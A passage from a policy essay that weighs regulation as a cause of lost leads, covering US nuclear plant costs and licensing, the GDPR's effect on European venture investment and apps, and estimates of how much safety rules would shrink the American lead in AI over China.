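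The widely cited *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks a plant's cost into 61 parts. It attributes 72% of the increase in the cost of one standard Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs. These cover engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, not the concrete, pipes and labour that go into the plant itself.

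Safety rules did not necessarily cause the full 72% of the increase. Indirect costs rise when a new rule makes engineers redo their drawings, but they also rise when a delivery is late or a site is badly planned. In a survey of workers at six nuclear plants, a lack of materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time, and Eash-Gates and colleagues consider this shortage largely unrelated to safety requirements.

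The study estimates the effect of safety rules only for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. Between 1976 and 2017, inspections and other direct safety interference on site caused roughly 30% of the increase in that building's direct cost. That direct cost was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress applies the 30% to the whole plant, but the study doesn't support this, and the true share could be higher or lower. Even for the containment building, 30% may be too low, because the study counted some effects of new quality rules under other categories, such as research and development.

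Between 1972 and 1976, the reported cost of new reactors rose by 136%. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that it would have risen by about 60% if it had followed general construction prices and interest rates. The remainder, more than half of the increase, includes the effects of new safety and environmental requirements and longer licensing, but also of shortages of skilled workers and parts in an industry that had grown too fast. They think the effects of opponents' intervention, including the stricter rules it helped bring about, dominated after 1970. That seems plausible, but they based this judgment on the industry's history, not a statistical test.

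Reactor costs also rose less than early prices suggest. Between 1962 and 1966, General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 plants at fixed prices and lost roughly $1 billion on them. Utilities used those prices to estimate what later reactors would cost, so part of the apparent increase was the gap between what the early plants sold for and what they cost to build.

### Why utilities stopped ordering

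In 1974 demand for electricity grew unusually slowly because of the oil crisis, a recession and mild weather. Utilities had been ordering plants expecting demand to keep rising quickly, and that year they delayed an estimated 36% of the reactors under construction. Most of these delays were voluntary and lasted about two years. Much of the lateness of American reactors in this period therefore did not come from democratic deliberation.

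Utilities were also short of money. In 1973 one in Georgia postponed two reactors after regulators refused to let it charge customers more. That refusal was a public decision too, but it concerned electricity prices and would have hurt plans for any expensive power station.

High interest rates are a weaker explanation than they look. After adjusting for high inflation, the Energy Information Administration found that the interest rate on reactor construction was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Real rates became painfully high only after 1981, long after the rush of orders had ended. Before then, the difficulty for utilities was raising cash, because inflation reduced the burden of their old debts but did not help them pay current bills.

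Coal plants faced the same slump without reactor licensing, and utilities ordered few of those either in 1975 and 1976. But cancellations of nuclear plants exceeded new orders, so the slump hit reactors harder, partly because they took so long to build. A utility that needs ten years to build a plant has to guess demand ten years ahead. By lengthening construction, regulation made a wrong guess more likely and more expensive, so it makes little sense to treat the rules and the slump as separate causes.

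Utilities also made choices that raised their own costs. They kept ordering larger reactors because they expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, but the Energy Information Administration found that the larger plants took so much longer to build that the saving disappeared. Utilities that managed construction themselves built for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. Both groups dealt with the same regulator, so the rules can't explain the difference, though the utilities that managed their own construction may have been more capable to begin with.

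### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but the NRC stopped issuing licences for a time and then imposed hundreds of new requirements, including for plants already under construction.

The effect on those plants seems to have been severe. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors under construction at the time of the accident had median costs 2.8 times as high as those already finished, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

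That comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect. A reactor begun in 1970 is in the later group only if it was still unfinished in 1979, so the group includes projects that were already in trouble, along with newer designs. Not all of them went badly. Florida's St. Lucie 2 was under construction in 1979, and its builders finished it in six years at a moderate cost.

The Three Mile Island accident came too late to explain the fall in orders. In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler note that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs stopped falling and began to rise in several countries in the late 1960s and 1970s. The new rules after 1979 made existing projects much more expensive and gave utilities another reason not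 to resume ordering reactors.

### France and South Korea

France gave the public far less say. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the country's main nuclear programme in 1974 without a parliamentary vote. Communities near the sites could comment at official inquiries, and some protested fiercely, but they had few ways to stop a plant. A single state utility, EDF, ordered reactors from a single supplier and did much of the engineering itself. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that EDF usually built its standard 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months, while American plants of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200.

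We would expect this if deliberation were the problem, but France also had standard designs and one experienced customer. American utilities chose among four main suppliers, and about 20 engineering firms adapted the designs for each customer. French costs still rose whenever EDF moved to a larger, more complicated design. Koomey and colleagues argue that the official figures omit €10 billion of construction-related costs, so the French record was probably less good than it looks.

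South Korea built reactors both before and after it became a democracy. Its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972 under an authoritarian government, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Its two cheapest, begun in 1997, ten years after it democratised, cost $1,690 per kilowatt. Over that time the country had settled on a standard design, which one state company built repeatedly. The cost figures come from that company, and no independent auditor has checked them.

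South Korea has also tried a formal pause. In 2017 the government halted work on two partly built reactors for about three months while a panel of 471 citizens considered whether to finish them. The question came late in the process, but the short pause produced a clear answer. About 60% voted to go ahead, and construction resumed.

Benson (2022), in *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, used reactors around the world to test whether construction is slower where regional and local governments have more authority. A typical large reactor took about eight months longer to build for each standard step up in decentralisation. The result disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model, so differences in design may explain it. Even if the result holds, eight months is small next to the gap in construction time between France and the United States.

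### Hearings, changing rules or economics?

The evidence suggests that American utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly for economic reasons. Orders rose after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, then collapsed when electricity demand and financing did. Changing rules probably harmed plants already under construction more than any other outside factor, although poor management made the damage worse.

The hearings themselves had the least effect on construction. The Shoreham plant, on Long island in New York, is an exception. The NRC's former project manager for the plant, in a comment on Pielke's article, recalls that the county and the state governor refused to take part in planning for an evacuation. The owner had finished building the plant, but it never went into commercial service. Elected local officials in effect vetoed it after the construction money was spent, when doing so was about as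 expensive as it could be.

The hearings and the changing rules had a common source. Opponents who lost at one plant after another won in Congress and the courts, and the rules changed as a result. Democratic deliberation therefore did contribute to the decline. The harm came mainly from reopening questions after construction had begun, and much less from the time spent on them beforehand.

### Losing the skill to build

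Once the orders stopped, engineers and welders who knew how to build reactors retired or moved to other work, and factories stopped making the parts. This made construction harder when the industry tried again. In South Carolina, two utilities abandoned a pair of half-built reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. In Georgia, the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion.

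Vogtle is a good test of whether the old licensing process was the obstacle, because the project didn't use that process. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence that permits construction and, subject to conditions, operation, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains. Vogtle's owners received theirs in 2012, before the main construction began, and the project still ran years late.

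Pielke cites the US Department of Energy's explanation that builders started before the engineering was complete, modules arrived late, between 40% and 80% of some components failed their tests, and few workers had ever built a reactor. At Vogtle and in South Carolina, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's own guidelines assumed, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. But the federal regulator, the NRC, also required Westinghouse in 2009 to strengthen the reactor's outer building against aircraft impact, seven years after the company had applied for approval of the design.

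France's experience suggests that a long gap in construction can delay later reactors even under a very different political system. The reactor that EDF began building at Flamanville in 2007, after many years without a new start, joined the grid about twelve years late. New requirements introduced during manufacturing also contributed to the delay, so lost practice was not the only cause.

### Where the United States, China and Russia stand

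The United States still has more working reactors than any other country, but it has lost its lead in building them. China had around thirty under construction in 2025, about half of the world's total, and Pielke thinks it could overtake American capacity within a decade. He cites research finding that the cost of Chinese reactors fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for an early plant with imported French technology to about $1,300 for the newest, mostly because Chinese factories learned to make the parts. The MIT Climate Portal puts costs in China, Russia, India and South Korea well below $3,000 per kilowatt. Outsiders can't check most of the Chinese figures, but they can see how fast China is building.

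Russia leads in reactor exports. Its state company, Rosatom, has taken on plants in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India, often with loans from the Russian government. China has exported reactors mainly to Pakistan. American designs still find buyers, and Poland has chosen Westinghouse for its first nuclear plant. But customers who want a supplier that has built many plants recently, and a government willing to lend the money, have more reason to look elsewhere. Faster American licensing would not quickly provide that experience or financing.

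The federal government has still been trying to speed up licensing. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes how, on instructions from Congress, the NRC began work in 2019 on a licensing route for any type of reactor. Congress passed another reform law in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That December, the agency finished its safety review of a reactor that the company TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled.

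Reviews can be much quicker than they were, but it is less clear that this will produce many reactors. In the early 2000s Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle an expected wave of applications. The wave never came, and the agency had to shrink again.

Rebuilding the skill will depend more on how many plants utilities order. Vogtle's second new reactor cost less than its first, so American crews can still learn. The Department of Energy estimates that suppliers would need five to ten orders for the same design before they invest and costs fall substantially. The competitive loss in construction has lasted more than forty years, long enough to call it lasting even if a run of orders eventually reverses it.

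## GDPR: do privacy rules explain Europe's lag in digital technology?

Companies can launch apps in the European Union without the prior approval that utilities need to run reactors, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions on how organisations use personal data. Critics of AI regulation often cite the GDPR to explain why Europe has no company like Google. Economists can test this claim unusually well because commercial databases track venture deals in detail and app stores list every app they offer.

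### What the GDPR requires

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. The European Parliament and the member governments adopted it in April 2016, and it became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Until then, companies kept using data under national laws based on a 1995 directive, so the long deliberation did not stop their work.

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as an email address or a phone's location. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use it. Consent is the best known, and summaries of the law sometimes present it as the only one, but a company can also rely on a contract with the customer, for example, or on a "legitimate interest" of its own. According to *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*, a study of Apple's app store, organisations must also:

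- collect only the data they need for their purpose
- let people see, correct and erase the data held about them
- keep records of how they use data, and appoint a data protection officer if they handle a lot of highly sensitive data
- report data breaches to the regulator and tell the people affected.

Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

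The rules also bind foreign companies that serve people in the EU. A Californian developer with users in France has to comply, just as a German drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell in the United States. This reduces the advantage the GDPR can give foreign rivals but doesn't remove it. A start-up usually finds its first customers at home, so a French one has to comply from the start, while an American one can grow large before it has any European users.

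Regulators can still use the GDPR to stop a product. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. In June 2024 Meta put off training its AI models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator objected, and didn't start until the following May. Both delays affected American companies, so they did little to put European developers further behind.

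### American investors pulled back

The best evidence of harm concerns venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2019 to compare industries that depend heavily on data with those that depend on it less, in both Europe and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, financing rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the comparison groups.

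Comparing data-heavy industries with others removes some confounders, as the extra comparison did in the study of stem cell research and RNA interference. Brexit or an American tax cut, for example, could have discouraged American investment in all of Europe's industries. The estimate is too low if the GDPR also hurt the less data-heavy industries, which is likely because almost every company holds some personal data. It overstates Europe's loss if American investors moved their money from European advertising start-ups to European battery start-ups.

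The figure also measures the number of funding rounds rather than the amount invested, and it includes only rounds without a European investor. If an American fund that used to invest alone in Berlin now brings in a Berlin partner, the figure falls even though the start-up still gets its money. Start-ups may still lose some American advice and contacts. Jin and colleagues found that Americans became less likely to lead rounds or invest alone, and lead investors often give founders both.

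Many summaries give different figures because they rely on an earlier version of the same paper. In that version, from June 2025, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared Europe directly with the United States, without the extra comparison between industries. They found that American investors led 20.63% fewer European deals each month and that the amount invested in those deals fell by 13.15%. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) and a summary by ITIF round these figures to 21% and 13%. The 19.2% measures a different class of deals against a different benchmark, so it isn't a corrected version of the similar 20.63%.

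In the earlier version, European investors completed 12.98% fewer deals in Europe, but this fall was not statistically significant. The decline may still be real, since the data could have been too noisy to confirm it. Deals that combined American and European investors became about 37% more likely. NBER's summary instead gives this as 37 percentage points, a much larger change that would raise a share of 20% to 57% rather than 27%. According to the summary, the American pullback also eased over time, as we would expect if investors were adapting to the law.

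The first study of the question, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), covered a much shorter period, from July 2017 to September 2018, with only about four months under the new law. Jia, Jin and Wagman found 17.6% fewer deals a week and 39.6% less money in the average deal, with the worst effects on companies up to three years old. But an investor who waited over the summer for clearer guidance would look the same in these data as one who had given up on Europe. Investors had good reason to wait, since Google, Apple and other platforms that start-ups depend on were still announcing their compliance plans in May 2018.

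The study's data also began more than a year after the EU adopted the law, so the study understated the harm if investors had already pulled back. The published version used more than two years of data from before the GDPR and almost a year from after it, which addressed both problems. According to INFORMS, its publisher, European deals still fell considerably compared with those in the United States and the rest of the world. This makes it less likely that investors had merely postponed their deals.

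None of these estimates goes beyond 2019, so nobody knows whether the decline lasted two years or five. Extending them would be difficult because California's privacy law took effect in January 2020 and the pandemic began soon afterwards. Results from an unconnected group would be especially useful because the Data Catalyst Institute, a think tank, supported two of the researchers behind the early papers.

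### Apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studies 4.1 million Android apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It finds that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, it estimates that the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

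The third of apps that departed could have accounted for a tiny share of use. App stores contain huge numbers of apps that hardly anyone uses, and developers may delete a neglected app rather than study a privacy law. The missing new apps are more worrying, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed. If developers launch half as many, some of the apps they never launch would have become popular. Consumers could therefore suffer a lot of harm even if most of the lost apps were worthless, though the estimated one-third reduction in use comes from the model, not direct observation.

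There was also no good control group, because every app with European users had to comply, wherever its developer lived. In the same period, Google began requiring new apps to target a recent version of Android. That rule, which took effect in August 2018, may have deterred some of the same developers.

Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, that is little evidence of whether Europe fell behind in a technological race. Developers all over the world sell through Google Play, so the market could shrink without changing Europe's position relative to the United States. Determining who gained requires knowing where the developers were based.

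The Apple study, *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*, compares the country where an app's publisher had its headquarters with the country where people used the app. It covers 27,745 such pairs of countries over 26 months between 2017 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, European apps lost places in European charts of top apps to foreign apps.

The study attributes this mainly to Europeans worrying less about foreign apps once the same law covered both foreign and European apps. The change was larger for free apps, which tend to raise more privacy concerns than paid ones, and for app categories that need more data. It was largest in the countries most sensitive about privacy. European apps did no worse in charts outside Europe, so compliance doesn't seem to have damaged their quality.

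These results are evidence against the claim that the GDPR was disguised protectionism, and they suggest that it gave consumers more confidence. But they are discouraging for European companies' competitive position. A privacy rule can make a market work better and still help foreign companies more than domestic ones. European companies' loss may be small, because an app chart has a fixed number of places, so a European app can drop out without losing any users.

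The two studies can both be right, since Apple's charts cover only the most successful apps and most of the apps that left Google Play were probably obscure.

Research on start-ups also found mixed effects. Martin, Matt and colleagues (2019), in *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation*, interviewed founders and data protection experts and identified six ways in which companies responded to the GDPR. Three held innovation back, such as abandoning a product, and three stimulated it, such as inventing tools that help other companies comply. Interviews can show how a rule affects companies, but not whether the gains outweighed the losses. The compliance tools are also a doubtful gain for Europe, because unless they sell abroad, the money for them comes from other European companies.

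### Could effects this large explain the gap?

GDPR's effects on investment are much too small to explain Europe's lag. NBER, using the June 2025 version of the study, puts the fall in American investment in Europe at about $1.6 billion a year. ITIF's *GDPR reduced EU VC investment in technology 26 percent* (2025) puts the gap between American and European venture investment from 2015 to 2024 at $1.21 trillion, or $121 billion a year. The American pullback is about 1.3% of that gap. This figure leaves out any retreat by European investors and any later growth that the missing companies would have achieved, but the true loss would have to be nearly forty times the American pullback to account for half of the gap.

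ITIF itself gives a much higher estimate, blaming the GDPR for a 26% fall in European venture investment relative to the United States. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of economic output in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. If the GDPR had cut the European figure by 26% throughout that decade, the figure would have been about 0.27% without the law (0.2 ÷ 0.74). That is still well under half the American level, and the GDPR would explain about 14% of the gap. But the GDPR was not in force for the whole decade, and ITIF describes the gap as "already substantial" before the law.

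The GDPR also came too late to be the original cause of Europe's lag. American companies dominated search, social media, online shopping and cloud computing well before it took effect in May 2018. Europe had lost its lead in mobile phones by then, too. The Finnish company Nokia made about 40% of the world's mobile phones around 2008, but it struggled to match the software on iPhones and Android phones, and it sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. That year Google bought DeepMind, the leading AI company in London.

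Privacy law also does not easily explain differences within Europe. Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU and still attracts more venture capital than any other European country. Sweden produced Spotify and the payments company Klarna, which both rely heavily on customers' data, while larger countries with the same privacy rules have done worse.

### Bradford's four explanations

The shortage of capital is the easiest to document of the four causes that Bradford blames instead of regulation. Since 2013 European venture funds have raised about $794 billion less than American ones, according to figures that Jia and colleagues cite. The United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. A European start-up can often find its first million euros at home, but it may need an American investor to raise a hundred million. This dependence makes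 the GDPR's effect on American investors more harmful than it would be in a country with plenty of its own capital.

But weak prospects for European companies may partly explain the shortage of capital. Investors fund companies they expect to succeed, so if other rules made European companies less promising, less money would follow. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that low investment could in principle reflect a shortage of ventures worth funding, though they think the supply of money is a persistent problem too.

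Europe's market is large but fragmented. A company in Ohio can sell to more than 300 million people in one language, while a company in Portugal has to translate its product many times and deal with different national rules on tax, employment and consumer protection to reach a similar number. Online services can add users at little extra cost, so if a European company is slow to expand across borders, an American competitor may reach those users first. The GDPR was partly an attempt to reduce this fragmentation by replacing separate national privacy laws with a single text. It only partly succeeded, because each country's regulator still enforces it and they don't always agree.

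Bankruptcy law affects who is willing to start a company. In Germany, people who went bankrupt generally had to wait six years for their old debts to be cleared, until a reform in 2020 cut this to three. In America, it usually takes months. Most start-ups fail, so a law that keeps failed founders in debt for years will discourage some talented people from trying, and may push others towards safer businesses.

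Immigration contributes to Europe's lag because the United States draws founders from everywhere, including Europe. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, found in 2022 that immigrants had helped found more than half of America's private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. Some of these founders would have succeeded elsewhere, but many came for American universities, colleagues and investors, so the effect of immigration is closely tied to Europe's shortage of capital.

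All four problems are older than the GDPR, so they fit the timing of Europe's lag better than the GDPR does. But Bradford's argument still leaves governments with some responsibility, because bankruptcy terms, immigration policy and the obstacles between national markets are largely matters of law. Europe may well have fallen behind in digital technology because of its rules, but mostly because of rules that don't concern the technology's safety or privacy.

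### Older rules and the Draghi report

Defenders of the regulatory explanation can answer that the GDPR was only the latest of many burdens. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, dates Europe's mistake to the 1990s. Some evidence supports this view. The economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found that online advertising became significantly less effective in Europe after countries adopted an earlier EU directive on privacy in electronic communications. Advertising paid for the growth of Google and Facebook, so a European website that earned less from each visitor would have had less money to compete.

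That directive dates from 2002, when Google was already growing fast, and American websites also had to deal with it when they showed advertisements to Europeans. It also explains little of Europe's weakness in cloud computing, a business that depends mainly on huge investments in data centres. Earlier privacy rules probably made things somewhat worse for European companies that relied on advertising and were already in a weak position.

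The idea that regulatory burdens add up is harder to dismiss. A small company that can cope with one law may give up when it faces five. Studies that compare the months before and after May 2018 can only detect what changed at that time, so they can't measure the burden of earlier rules. If the GDPR did more harm because companies were already struggling with other rules, removing it alone would help less than removing several rules together.

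Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made this case in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He criticised the GDPR in particular because countries apply it inconsistently. But he also blamed the incomplete single market and the lack of capital for growing companies, so he agreed with much of Bradford's diagnosis. The two differ mainly over how much weight to give technology regulation.

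Draghi's count shows that Europe's rules are complicated, but it doesn't measure their cost, and some of the laws make it easier to do business across borders. He also reported that close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that grew to be worth more than $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. But the GDPR was enforceable for only the last three and a half of those years. A founder who needs a very large investment has a strong reason to move to the United States, which has 137 large funds, regardless of its privacy law.

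### Europe's attempt to simplify its rules

Draghi's report helped persuade European governments to act, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's laws on data, privacy and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission pitched it as saving €5 billion by 2029. This is about 0.03% of the EU's annual economic output. The package could matter more if it encourages people to start companies, since an estimate of saved paperwork leaves out products that nobody would otherwise have built.

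The part on AI has become law. The AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them received final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The same law also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

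One reason for the postponement was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* recounts. In Germany in the 1980s, the lack of a gene technology law kept Hoechst's factory closed, whereas the missing AI standards delayed the rule, and companies could keep selling their systems. They still have to plan products without knowing exactly what the law will demand, and that kind of uncertainty seems to have worried investors in 2018.

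The postponement doesn't cover the act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Those rules have applied since August 2025. It also leaves most of the high-risk requirements intact. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time.

The changes to the GDPR have moved more slowly. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that it would not always cover information that could identify someone. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the member governments rejected the idea in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The governments did support letting companies use sensitive data to develop AI, with added safeguards. They would also stop requiring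 consent for some cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' devices, so that people see fewer cookie banners.

Industry finds the wider effort too slow and digital-rights groups think it goes too far, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. The two sides do share some common ground. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that Europe's rules have become complicated faster than they have become useful. But he thinks competitiveness depends on good rules, because businesses invest where they can rely on protection and predict enforcement. On that view, repeatedly reopening the GDPR could itself do harm.

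The European Parliament still has to agree on its position before it can negotiate with the governments. Its talks on the package stopped in early December 2026 because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was split, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. More than two years after Draghi's report, companies still have to follow the GDPR as the EU adopted it in 2016.

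## How much of a lead in AI would safety rules use up?

European companies were already behind in digital technology when the GDPR took effect, whereas American AI companies are ahead. Whether safety rules would use up the American lead depends on how long it is and what kind of delay the rules would cause.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Most of the recent estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use but not download. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts Kimi about three months behind, because a publicly available closed model had first scored as high 93 days earlier on an index designed for comparisons over time.

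The gap seems larger in cybersecurity. The top open-weight model in that field in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The estimate is based on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160 and the two leading American models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

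These are imperfect measures of the gap between the United States and China, because companies in both countries make both kinds of model. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, the gap would have looked larger, even though Chinese AI would have been just as good. Laboratories in either country may also have stronger unreleased models.

The size of the lag also depends on which release date is used. Raschka counts from 4 November, when the weights came out and Kimi was 64 days behind. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was using it through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. The lag had grown to 93 days by December only because no better open-weight model had come out, and the next release could shrink it immediately. Because releases change the lag so abruptly, scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,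 prefers to fit smooth trend lines and compare those.

The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). The developer's own choice of tests put it about two months behind. CAISI included tests that outsiders had not seen, and companies can prepare a model for a published test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 tests, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. But in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of all but one American model on another index from the company whose scores Raschka used.

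Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025. The gap was always between four and 14 months, and it may be narrowing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

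A lead of three to eight months fits most of this evidence. Six months is a reasonable figure for the examples below, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Alexander's calculation

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the burden of safety rules. He starts by assuming that the United States has ten times China's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The rules he considers mostly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find, as California's SB 53 does.

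To price the testing, he looks at two nonprofits that already do it, METR and Apollo Research, whose annual budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. On a training run costing $25 billion, that is one part in a thousand. People who work at AI laboratories suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. Alexander adds perhaps another 1% for a future round of rules, such as outside audits. If the same money then buys 2% less training, the American advantage falls from 10 to about 9.8:

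10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

He also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2% increase in cost uses up just under 1% of that lead (log 1.02 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.0086), or three to six days.

Alexander's estimate is weakest where it treats delay as a financial cost. His contacts told him that most of the burden would be in "complexity, personnel, and delay", and he folded all three into a percentage of training costs. A company can spend more to hire testers, but it can't recover a month spent waiting for a regulator's answer. By his own conversion, a one-month wait uses up as much of the lead as a 10 to 21% increase in training costs, five to ten times the effect of the 2% he allows for.

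The tenfold figure is fairly accurate. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. But this advantage hasn't produced the lead of one to two years that Alexander assumed. If a tenfold advantage is worth only six months, a 2% increase in cost uses up less than two days, which helps his argument. A one-month delay, however, uses up a sixth of a six-month lead, compared with a twelfth or less of the lead he assumed.

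His percentages also apply only to giant training runs. For a company spending $100 million on a model, $25 million of testing would add 25% to the cost, so the relative cost of a law depends heavily on which companies it covers.

Alexander considers whether he might be wrong by a factor of ten and whether there might be ten such burdens. Ten successive increases of 10% would multiply costs by about 2.6 and leave the United States with a 3.9-fold advantage. That effect would not be trivial, but he argues that other policies matter far more. He cites Institute for Progress projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington let companies sell China advanced chips.

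That is a good reply to people who oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it chips. It doesn't show that the rules would use up little of the lead. Alexander's stronger argument is that some safety rules could lengthen the lead, for instance by making laboratories protect their models from Chinese spies.

### A wait before release or a slower pace

A fixed delay reduces a lead much less than one that keeps growing. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a law makes its companies wait a month before they release each new model. If they work on the next model during the wait, every model, including the tenth, comes out one month late, so the lead falls to five months and stays there.

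Now suppose a law slowed the research itself by 10%, perhaps by taking up researchers' time or limiting the size of their experiments. The delay in the first month would be about three days, which hardly anyone would notice. But American companies would make only 5.4 months of progress in the time Chinese companies made six, so a six-month lead would be gone after five years (6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months).

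A wait can slow a company's overall pace if work has to stop during it. If each model takes six months and the company stops all work during the month of waiting, it needs seven months per model. That is 14% slower, enough to erase the lead in three and a half years. Something like this happened to American nuclear plants when regulators kept issuing new rules during construction.

Both examples assume that China keeps its pace, but a follower that copies the leader may slow down too. Chinese companies have used the outputs of American models to train their own, a technique called distillation. Suppose half of China's progress depends on American progress. When the United States slows by 10%, China slows by 5%, so the gap closes half as fast and lasts ten years. More generally, for a six-month lead and a 10% slowdown:

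years until the lead is gone = 5 ÷ (1 − share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader)

If China depended entirely on copying, it would never catch up. The share of its progress that comes from copying is hard to measure, and it probably falls as China gets closer, because there is less left to copy.

| Effect of the rule | Lead after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
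| One-month wait before each release, work continues | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Research 10% slower | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | none |
| Research 10% slower, half of the rival's progress depends on the leader | 5.4 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |

A required wait might also delay public release by less than its full length, because companies already hold models back. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders of computer systems. If officials could review a model during this kind of limited release, a one-month requirement might delay the public release by only two or three weeks.

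### China's own rules

Chinese companies also have to wait, because their government requires a security assessment before they release a generative AI service to the public. The assessment took about six months for Baidu's chatbot but only weeks for most leading models after it. If an American review took a month and a Chinese one took two weeks, the American lead would shrink by two weeks.

People often object that China's rules mainly control content. A technical standard China issued in 2024 supports this. It lists 31 risks for companies to check, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

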